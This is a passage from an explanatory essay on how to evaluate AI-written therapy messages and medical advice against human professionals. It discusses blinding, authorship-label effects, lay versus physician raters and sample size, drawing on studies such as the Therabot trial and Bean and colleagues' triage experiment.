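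Blinding the raters can't correct for decisions made before they see anything. The researchers decided which therapists to hire, how much practice they had in text therapy, and what instructions to give the standalone models. They also chose which result to put in the headline. An outside team could settle much of this by running the same comparison with a few dozen therapists who are used to working in text.

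### Recovery among users of the app

Therapist Brief also points out that high ratings for CBT skill don't establish how patients fare compared with those in standard therapy, how long any improvement lasts or who might be harmed. Rollwage and colleagues partly addressed these questions using 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for depression and anxiety, who used the app alongside treatment by a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the users with the highest exposure to the cognitive layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with lower exposure. According to the blog post on the study, only about 800 users had their symptoms tracked.

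These figures compare people who had more exposure to one part of the software with people who had less. Both groups used the app, and some people in the study also had a human therapist, so the figures don't compare AI with therapists.

That exposure was not randomly assigned. The layer does little during open conversation and is most active during structured exercises, so users who chose to do therapy exercises increased their own exposure. These users may be more motivated or less severely depressed, and in the NHS group they may also work harder with their human therapist. Improvement can also increase exposure, because someone who starts to feel better finds it easier to continue.

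Differences in motivation could produce the whole gap. As a made-up example, suppose the layer has no effect, and 65% of motivated users recover but only 20% of the others. If 70% of the high-exposure group is motivated, its recovery rate is 0.70 × 65% + 0.30 × 20% = 51.5%. If 28% of the low-exposure group is motivated, its rate is 32.6%. The groups would have to differ greatly in motivation, which is plausible because they are defined by how people used a therapy app.

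Limbic's earlier study, *Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the app has a more positive impact when patients use it more often, and the same caution applies. The company could test the layer directly by switching it on for a random half of its users, as long as the safety checks stayed on for everyone.

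### Written replies in a Danish online programme

The Danish experiment that Lamm reports had a narrower task, which was to answer one message from a patient in online CBT. The experiment had no company backing, and the team preregistered its plan. The CBT programme treats functional somatic disorder, in which people have persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Therapists support patients partly through written messages, and the researchers wanted to know whether a model could draft these for a therapist to edit.

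The researchers wrote fictitious patient messages, including typing errors. Four psychologists who worked in the programme answered them, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta that a clinic can run on its own computers. The researchers prompted the model without fine-tuning it, gave it the same treatment summary and target length as the psychologists, and used its first reply to each message. Fifty-four clinicians, nearly all from Denmark and Sweden, then rated both replies to five of the messages on a scale of 1 to 5.

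| Quality | Model | Psychologists | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 | −0.08 (−0.24 to 0.08) |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.37) |
| Adherence to the treatment | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.14) |

The model also scored slightly higher on professionalism (4.25 against 4.11), though the difference was not statistically significant. Lamm had predicted that the model would do better on overall quality and empathy, but considers both differences too small to matter.

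The psychologists were a stronger comparison group than the doctors in most studies of patient messages. They spent a median of 18 minutes on each reply, compared with about 66 seconds per question for the bariatric experts. Their replies were also nearly as long as the model's, with medians of 1,587 and 1,674 characters, so length can't explain much of the difference in ratings. The language difference might, because the psychologists wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while the model wrote in English. Translation could have made the human replies less warm, and empathy is the only quality on which the model clearly led.

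The intervals are narrow because 54 people rated the same few texts, but a different set of five pairs could have given another result, as with the *New York Times* quiz.

The blinding was weaker than it first appears. Clinicians recognised 63% of the model's replies, which Lamm describes as only slightly above chance, and 79% of the psychologists'. On the index that Petroff and colleagues recommend, this gives 0.627 − 0.214 = 0.41, slightly worse than in the AMIE clinic study. Lamm suggests that human replies were easier to recognise because their style was uneven and informal. Raters may also have leaned towards answering "human", as they did for about 58% of all replies. The survey's question about the source was on the same page as the ratings, so clinicians had a reason to look for clues while scoring.

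Written comments from thirty clinicians were less favourable to the model than the scores. The clinicians tended to describe its replies as polished but generic, and sometimes as too empathetic and not challenging enough. They found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more personal and concrete. Too much empathy and too little challenge are serious faults in CBT. A patient who has stopped going out for fear of symptoms may appreciate a sympathetic reply that tells them to take it easy, but such a reply can reinforce the avoidance that the treatment is trying to reduce. It could still score well on a five-point question about empathy, which doesn't measure that harm. Lamm also allows that the comments may be more negative because people are more likely to comment when they have a complaint. The experiment included no patients and no separate safety assessment.

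### Therabot and changes in symptoms

The trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, tests more directly whether patients get better, and it does use a fine-tuned model. Therabot's developers trained it on therapy dialogues that experts prepared for it. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The team gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

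Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell further in the Therabot group, as National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports:

| Average change in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms. That figure includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot. After eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved by more than half as much as those using Therabot, perhaps because many people sign up for a trial when they feel at their worst.

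Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results with those of gold-standard cognitive therapy from outpatient providers. The trial included no therapists, so this comparison relies on other studies, which recruited different patients in different ways. People who answer an advertisement for an app may be more open to a chatbot than people who ask a clinic for help. The claim that users formed as strong an alliance with Therabot as patients do with human therapists also relies on comparison with other studies. Participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had Therabot, and those on the waiting list may have felt worse because they had to wait.

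Therabot, too, was tested under human supervision. Staff checked its replies after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

The trial also can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because no participant used the same model without fine-tuning. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested a related question by randomly assigning 185 adults to a specialised therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments alone. The specialised chatbot did slightly better than ChatGPT, but the difference was not significant. Their trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage, and it did not test Limbic's layer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system rated much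 higher for technique will relieve symptoms much better.

ReachMD reports that a larger trial randomly assigned 995 university students in distress to 12 weeks with a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026) concludes that using the AI was associated with improvements in anxiety, depression and well-being, but not that the AI matched or beat group therapy. Students who felt a stronger alliance with the AI also improved more. This suggests that clients' own ratings may capture something that matters for recovery, although students who were already feeling better may simply have thought more highly of the program.

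## What happens when raters are told, or misled about, who wrote the text

Participants in Limbic's sessions were not told whether their therapist was human, but people who open a therapy app usually know. If knowing the source changes how people judge the work, a model that wins a blinded comparison could still lose to professionals in ordinary use. Researchers measure this effect by telling raters different things about who wrote the same text.

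### Three ways to measure the effect of a label

When the labels are true, one group rates the texts without knowing who wrote them, and another group rates the same texts with the real source shown. The difference between the two groups' ratings shows how disclosing the true source affects the ratings of each text. Without the unlabelled group, researchers couldn't tell whether a gap between labelled human work and labelled AI work came from the writing or from the label.

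In a swapped-label design, researchers tell some readers that a person wrote the AI text and that an AI wrote the human text. If labels are assigned at random, any difference in how readers rate the same text under the two labels must come from the label. However, researchers have to lie to readers, some of whom may not believe them. Without an unlabelled group, they also can't tell whether the human label raised the ratings or the AI label lowered them.

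Researchers can also have the same people rate the same text twice, once blind and once after learning the source. Comparing each person's two scores controls for differences in taste between raters, so the study needs fewer of them. But people may repeat their first score to seem consistent, or change it because they have guessed what the experiment is about. A control group that rates everything twice without learning the source would show how much scores change on a second reading.

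A little algebra connects the designs. Suppose that blind raters score the AI text t points above the human text, and that a "human" label is worth b points more than an "AI" label on either text. The AI text's lead is then:

- without labels: t
- with swapped labels: t + b
- with true labels: t − b

Suppose the AI text leads by t = 0.2 points when raters see no labels, and either text is rated b = 0.3 points higher when labeled human than when labeled AI. The AI text then trails by 0.1 points with true labels (t − b) and leads by 0.5 with swapped ones (t + b). This calculation assumes that the label has the same effect on both texts, which may not be true.

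Raters' own guesses about who wrote a text are no substitute for randomly assigned labels. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated unlabelled psychological advice. They preferred the AI's advice overall and could not tell it from the experts' advice, yet 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. They may have guessed that an expert wrote the advice because they liked it, as with the evaluators' guesses about AMIE, so the result does not establish a strong bias towards experts.

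### Physicians and their own difficult cases

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) had five physicians at an Israeli teaching hospital rate reports on complex questions about their own patients. The reports came from human researchers and three AI systems: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and OpenEvidence, a product made for clinicians. The team used all three systems through their ordinary websites, without fine-tuning.

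In the unblinded stage, each physician used all three systems on five cases, asked each system up to ten questions per case, and rated the final answers, 75 in all. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new cases and received four reports on each. Research staff produced three with the AI systems, and a human researcher wrote the fourth after searching the literature by hand. The team gave all four the same layout, length and style. The physicians knew that one report in each set was human, but not which one.

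The table gives the median blinded ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, with the range of the middle half of ratings in brackets.

| Quality | 25 human reports | 75 AI reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable for complex questions | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.042 |
| Relevant | 5 (4–5) | 4 (4–5) | 0.081 |
| Contained new information | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 0.034 |
| Clear | 4 (4–5) | 4 (4–4) | 0.010 |
| Professionally written | 5 (4–5) | 4 (4–5) | 0.063 |
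| Saved time | 4 (3–4) | 4 (2–4) | 0.3 |
| Met expectations | 4 (3–5) | 3 (3–4) | 0.050 |
| Suitable length | 4 (2–4) | 4 (2–4) | 0.5 |
| Overall | 4 (3.5–5) | 4 (3.5–4) | 0.10 |

The human reports were rated significantly higher on reliability, new information and clarity. None of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight qualities, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Still, wherever the ratings differed, they favoured the human reports, so a modest human lead is plausible. Any such lead would be that of researchers trained in literature reviews, since no specialist physicians wrote reports.

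The AI answers received an overall median rating of 4.0 in both stages. The middle half of ratings ran from 3.5 to 4.0 when the physicians were blinded and from 3.0 to 4.0 when they were not (p = 0.90).

This doesn't show that the physicians were indifferent to the source, because the stages differed in more than blinding. In the unblinded stage, the physicians had also questioned the systems themselves, about different cases. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had expected physicians to prefer answers they had obtained themselves, and such a preference could have cancelled out a penalty for AI. The team also calculated that, if ratings varied as much as they might, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more. The unblinded stage included no human reports, so nobody knows whether a human label would have widened the small gap in the table.

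The study is more informative about what blinded experts overlook. About 65% of the references in o1's reports were to works that did not exist, but the physicians were no less satisfied with them. All the sources in the human reports existed, yet those reports had no significant advantage overall. Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, as an explanation. That fits poorly with the blinded stage, in which the physicians didn't know which reports came from a machine. More likely, they rated what they read without looking up the references.

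### A bonus for human advertising copy

An advertising experiment published in 2023 included a group of raters who saw no authorship labels, which made it possible to separate a rise in ratings for human work from a drop in ratings for AI work. Ten professional content creators from the consulting firm Accenture wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and campaign messages on subjects such as hand washing. GPT-4, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, wrote its own versions. Two further sets of texts were joint work, in which either the human or GPT-4 had the final say over the other's draft. Each text was under 100 words.

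The researchers recruited 1,203 people online, and each rated ten texts produced the same way, for instance all by humans. Some were told nothing about how the texts were produced. Others were told the four possible methods but not which one applied. The rest were told which method was used.

People who were told nothing about who wrote the texts, and people who were told only the possible sources, were more satisfied with the texts that GPT-4 had written or finished. Full disclosure raised satisfaction with purely human texts by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and people imagining themselves as the seller would pay about 20% more to use them. It made no significant difference to the other three kinds of text. The researchers call this human favouritism rather than aversion to AI. Even with this increase, people rated GPT-4's work as equal to or better than the professionals'.

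The bonus is less certain than the published statistics suggest. The result for satisfaction implies a standard error of about 0.03 points. If individual scores typically vary by 1.3 points, two groups of 100 people giving ten ratings each would have a standard error of

1.3 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.06,

even if all 2,000 ratings were independent. They were not, since each person gave ten, so the true uncertainty is larger still and a rise of 0.09 could easily be chance. For the same reason, a modest penalty for AI could have gone unnoticed. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-4's short advertisements held up under disclosure than that labels only ever help humans.

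### Therapy transcripts and short stories

In psychotherapy, an authorship label alone reversed the result. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text*, describes an experiment in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate three transcripts from real therapy sessions and three from a custom version of ChatGPT. Dolan reports that the researchers trained this version on case studies and textbooks. That may mean fine-tuning, but "custom" can also describe a chatbot that was only given instructions and documents.

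The students rated the transcripts for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness in three rounds:

1. Without labels, they rated the AI transcripts higher on all three qualities.
2. With swapped labels, they again rated the AI transcripts higher, this time believing that a human therapist was speaking. The real therapists' transcripts, now labelled as AI, scored much lower.
3. With true labels, they rated the human transcripts higher on all three.

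In the notation above, t was positive because the AI led in the blind round, and b was larger than t because the result reversed with true labels. The fall in the human transcripts' scores is stronger evidence of a label effect than the AI's win in the swapped round, since the AI transcripts had already won without labels.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the students rated the same six transcripts three times in a fixed order. By the last round, they had learned that the earlier labels were false and that they had ranked a chatbot above members of their future profession, so some may have overcorrected. The blind result is also weaker if the real sessions took place aloud, because transcribed speech reads badly next to text that was written to be read.

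Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University avoided repeated ratings by giving each person one short story with one label. In the first study of their preprint, *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human-written or an AI-generated story. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written.

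Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the research had 1,682 participants and that the AI stories led by 6% on quality and 8% on engagement. These percentages depend on very few stories. A news report quoted in *Study: AI-generated stories rated better quality than human-written ones* describes three by humans and three by ChatGPT, matched by theme. The label effect is better supported because the same stories appeared under both labels.

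Other experiments on fiction also found a penalty for the AI label. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), study co-author Haoran Chu reports that people dislike a story they think is AI-written "whether it was or not". In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, researchers say they tried several ways to reduce the penalty for AI creative writing, with little success. The penalty applied even when AI had written only part of the text.

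### Doctors who ignored the label

By contrast, internal medicine faculty in a randomised study from October 2026 rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from. The strength of this evidence against a label effect depends on the size of the study.

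The result is surprising because many experts are thought to be especially wary of algorithms. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians.

A 2021 experiment helps reconcile these findings. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes how researchers showed doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, and varied separately whether the advice was correct and whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a radiologist. Human experts had written all of it. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* reports that 138 radiologists and 127 specialists in internal or emergency medicine took part. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI. The other doctors,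 who had less experience with X-rays, rated both sources about equally.

So whether a task falls within a doctor's specialty may matter more than being a doctor. Internists who ask for a consultation want help with something outside their specialty, as they did when reading X-rays. Radiologists can interpret the image themselves, and may also resent advice from a machine. The therapy students resemble the radiologists because they were judging work in their own field.

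The date may also matter, because by late 2026 models were far better than those of 2021 or 2023 and many more doctors had used one. But internists and emergency physicians already showed no clear preference for human advice in 2021, so better models aren't needed to explain why the faculty accepted AI advice in 2026.

Members of the public also discount AI medical advice, even though they have no specialty to defend. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 people judged identical advice attributed to a physician, an AI or both together. They judged it less favorably when the label mentioned AI, even if a physician was said to be supervising. People who can't check advice may rely on its source instead. The effect can be small. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 people found advice more credible from a human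 nurse than from AI, but the source accounted for only about 3% of the variation in credibility and 1% of the variation in whether they thought someone should follow it.

The question raters were asked could also explain part of the difference. An internist can check a recommended test or drug against the patient's case regardless of who suggested it. Empathy is harder to separate from its source, because many people think only someone with feelings can have it. Doctors may also accept AI advice for themselves while thinking less of a colleague who depends on it. In one randomised experiment, clinicians rated a fictional physician's clinical skill at 3.79 out of 7 when the physician used generative AI as the main decision-making tool, compared with 5.93 when the physician used none.

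### Which rating matters?

Blinding is useful because raters then judge only the text. A hospital that wants to know whether a model gives better advice than its staff learns little from a score that also reflects the raters' opinions of AI. Those opinions differ between groups and may change within a few years, so ratings of labelled text can become outdated even if the model stays the same.

Labels can also cause plain mistakes. The therapy students changed their ratings of factual correctness when the labels changed, although the transcripts stayed the same. People in the advertising experiment offered more for the same words when the label said a professional had written them, although a seller's customers would never learn who wrote the advertisement.

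The case for labelled ratings is that people usually know what they are using. The patients in the Boston clinic knew that AMIE was an AI, and fewer than half of them found it honest and trustworthy. If a patient ignores good advice because it came from a machine, the advice doesn't help them, even if it scored well in a blinded test.

The source can also be part of what people want. Someone reading a novel may value contact with another person's mind, and someone in therapy may need to feel that another person understands. Calling this a bias assumes that only the words matter. That assumption is reasonable for a drug dose, which is right or wrong whoever recommends it, but much less so for a love letter. People who agree that raters should ignore the source when judging accuracy could therefore still disagree about whether raters should ignore it when judging a poem.

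Whether a blinded preference predicts what people choose in practice is a separate, factual question. In the notation above, an AI text keeps its lead under true labels only if t is larger than b. *AI-Written Doctor's Notes?* reports that nearly 1,500 patients of the Duke University health system compared messages by AI and by a physician, and that their preference for the AI's messages shrank but did not disappear when they learned the source. With the therapy transcripts, the lead reversed. With Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned fiction, a label would more easily overturn the experts' narrow preference on quality (58%) than the general readers' (70%).

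Labelled ratings do not reliably predict behaviour either, because labels may affect what people say about a text more than how they use it. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* describes an experiment with a story that GPT-4 wrote in the style of Jason Brown. People said they preferred human-written stories, but most spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI as on one that was not. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists similarly gave AI-labelled advice lower ratings, but correct advice improved their diagnoses and incorrect advice misled them whatever its supposed source.

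People choosing a service also know things about it besides its source. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* describes an experiment in which American adults chose between mock medical visits, some openly conducted by AI. They were up to 32.5% more likely to choose the AI when it was described as at least as good as medical specialists, and a clinician's involvement also made them more likely to choose it. A blinded comparison with specialists is one way to test such a description.

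Sometimes a blinded test matches the conditions in which the text will be used. Wine Access did not tell its customers whether a person or a model had written the newsletters, so the sales figures reflect how the company would use the text in practice, without a label. If the company had to disclose AI authorship, those figures might no longer apply.

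## Whether lay raters can tell a correct answer from a wrong one

Hiding the source keeps raters' opinions of AI out of their ratings, but it doesn't give them medical knowledge. Patients' ratings of unlabelled answers show which answers they prefer, but are evidence of correctness only if lay people tend to rate correct answers above wrong ones.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell language models' correct answers from their wrong ones. The 122 participants read answers and explanations from three models, mostly on subjects they knew little about, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their score was how often they were more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Participants scored about 0.59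 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models' explanations left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

In a follow-up experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This is a reason not to treat patients' preference for longer answers as a sign of accuracy. However, the experiment used exam and trivia questions, and participants had no personal stake in the result.

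### Accurate and inaccurate answers from GPT-3

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested lay people on medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions without fine-tuning or special prompting. Four physicians then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as accurate if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe", and as inaccurate if most chose "maybe" or "no". By this standard, 44% of GPT-3's answers were inaccurate.

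About 300 people took part across three separate experiments. The blinded ratings of validity and trust come from 96 of them. Each judged ten answers drawn from a set of 30 by doctors and 30 accurate and 30 inaccurate ones by GPT-3. All ratings except validity use a scale of 1 to 5.

| Lay rating | Doctors | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share answering yes) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
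| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, and the inaccurate ones scored about as well as the doctors'. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in raters' intention to follow the advice. All three averaged 40 to 47 words, so length can't explain these results. The doctors' replies were hasty and sometimes full of typing errors, so differences in clarity might.

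The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters most here. Lay people rated the accurate ones slightly higher on every measure in the table, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Even if the gap in validity is real, it is too small to be of much use. If the 60 AI answers were typical of all 150, then learning that a lay rater called an answer valid lowers the chance that it was inaccurate only from 44% to

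(0.44 × 0.87) / (0.44 × 0.87 + 0.56 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

A lay rater's "no" would be more informative than a "yes". It would raise the chance that an answer is inaccurate from 44% to about 67%, although lay people rejected only 13% of the inaccurate answers.

One example in the paper shows why such errors are hard to notice. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This sounds suitably cautious, and only a reader who knows that subcutaneous emphysema is different from the lung disease emphysema could notice the error.

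However, the way the team established accuracy weakens this result. "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, so an answer could be labeled "inaccurate" because three physicians chose "maybe", even if nobody found a false statement in it. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians judged answers from AI and doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower. Some of the "inaccurate" answers might therefore have passed a blinded review.

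Shekar and colleagues also describe some of the advice as potentially harmful, but their physicians did not rate harm. The experiment is good evidence that lay people seldom notice questionable advice, but weaker evidence about how they respond to dangerous advice.

### Ten lay people and five physicians

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer 30 questions from r/AskDocs. These newer models were prompted rather than fine-tuned. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

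| Rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

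The physicians clearly separated GPT-5 from the other two models, while the lay raters trusted all three almost equally. The lay raters still noticed differences between the models, ranking them in the same order as the physicians on whether an answer gave clear steps and in the opposite order on ease of understanding.

Their similar trust scores may also reflect the wording of the question. The survey defined trustworthiness as whether an answer sounded "reliable and believable", and all three models write answers that sound reliable. The lay raters were not asked whether the answers were accurate. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted AI health answers more because of their clear explanations and objective tone, which wrong answers can also have.

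Physicians tended to give higher ratings for accuracy and completeness to the GPT-5 answers that lay people found harder to understand (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). This is plausible, because a fuller answer names more conditions and tests. But each correlation is based on only 30 questions, so the true value could be close to zero. The team also calculated 45 such correlations, of which about two would reach significance by chance alone. Eight did, including one in the opposite direction, where lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate (0.47).

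The lay group was too small and too uniform to represent patients. Its ten members were about 25 on average, nine lived in Europe, and all were studying for a degree or had one. Older patients with several illnesses, who need medical advice most, might find different answers clear or trustworthy.

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports that lay and clinical ratings differed. Thirty lay people were most satisfied with AI answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated AI answers about endocrinology highest for quality and empathy. But lay satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the lay raters may have had no preference.

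### From a good answer to a good decision

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what lay people do with a model's answers, rather than how they rate them. Their randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

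| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss occurred before anyone had to judge an answer. Researchers gave the models the full scenario when testing them alone, but users often left out important details. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In one pair of conversations about a bleed on the brain, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

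The rest of the loss occurred when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than they would have by picking from the suggestions at random.

Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably reflect how much the chatbots had helped. GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical use, although they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying conditions. Participants across the trial were more confident when they had chosen the right level of care, so they had some awareness of their mistakes. Some also caught the chatbots' errors. One user steered Llama 3 back to the right diagnosis after it had misinterpreted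 the symptoms of a kidney stone.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six newer models chose an acceptable level of care in 82% of structured test cases and 79% of cases written as ordinary messages. The cases differed from those in Bean's study, and the models worked alone, so the figures don't show whether people now make better use of the advice. A newer model may ask about the missing detail, which would prevent some of the failures. But it could still offer several possibilities and leave the patient to choose.

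### What lay people judge better than experts

Lay people are still worth including as raters even though they judge accuracy poorly, because they know best whether they understood an answer, whether its tone was bearable and whether it dealt with what they had asked. Experts can easily misjudge all of these. A physician, for example, may not notice that "cardiac preload" is jargon. If Afolabi and colleagues had asked only physicians, GPT-5 would have looked best on almost everything, and they would not have learned that its answers were the hardest to understand.

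Lay people can also recognise poor emotional support. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), patients with type 2 diabetes rated AI about four points lower for psychological support than for convenience, and physicians independently made the same criticism. AMIE's patients in Boston were also less impressed by its empathy than the physicians were.

Lay raters can best judge whether an answer addresses a person's worry when they asked the question themselves. Someone rating an answer to a stranger's question can tell whether it is readable, but has to guess whether it addressed what was worrying the stranger. Most of the lay raters in these experiments were rating answers to strangers' questions.

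The limits of lay ratings also depend on the subject. General readers agreed little about fiction, mostly because their tastes differed, but medical advice can be wrong no matter how many people like it.

### An answer with one dangerous error

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, hurts his back and asks what to take for the pain. Answer A is sympathetic, explains why backs seize up, suggests heat and gentle walking, lists the warning signs that need a doctor, and recommends ibuprofen with meals. Answer B tells him only to avoid ibuprofen, because combining it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol.

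Everything in A is reasonable except the ibuprofen, which could put him in hospital. With invented but plausible numbers, the ratings might look like this:

| Question | Who answers | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer do you prefer? | 100 patients | 72 | 28 |
| How clear is it, from 1 to 5? | 100 patients | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| How good is it overall, from 1 to 5? | Three physicians | 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 3 |
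| Could anything in it seriously harm this patient? If so, what? | Three physicians | Yes: ibuprofen with warfarin | No |
| What would you take tonight? | 100 other patients, half per answer | 41 of 50 say ibuprofen | 2 of 50 say ibuprofen |

A wins on preference and clarity, even though the patients accurately reported what they liked and understood. Overall scores from physicians don't solve the problem either. One of the three physicians noticed the ibuprofen and gave A a 1, but both answers average 3.7. If the researchers used the median, as Brodeur and colleagues did, A would win by 5 to 4.

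Physicians catch the error when asked about harm because they have to check the drugs instead of weighing one bad sentence against several good ones. They also need to know that the man takes warfarin. If even one physician says "yes", researchers should look more closely at the answer. They should then count such answers separately, because an average can hide them. If a model scores 4.5 on 49 answers and 1 on the fiftieth, its average falls by only 0.07.

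Patients answer the last question in the table, and a pharmacist marks their replies against the correct advice. This shows how many patients would act on the error without requiring them to spot it. It can also reveal a problem with B. Two people would still take ibuprofen after reading B's warning against it, so the warning may need to be clearer.

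## Planning a comparison: sample size, margins and reporting rules

Even with suitable raters and questions, researchers can collect too few independent judgements or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Most experiments described so far report hundreds or thousands of ratings, but these often concern a few dozen texts or come from a few people.

### How much a judgement is worth

Experts who usually agree add little by judging the same passages again. The design effect measures how much information such overlap costs:

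design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

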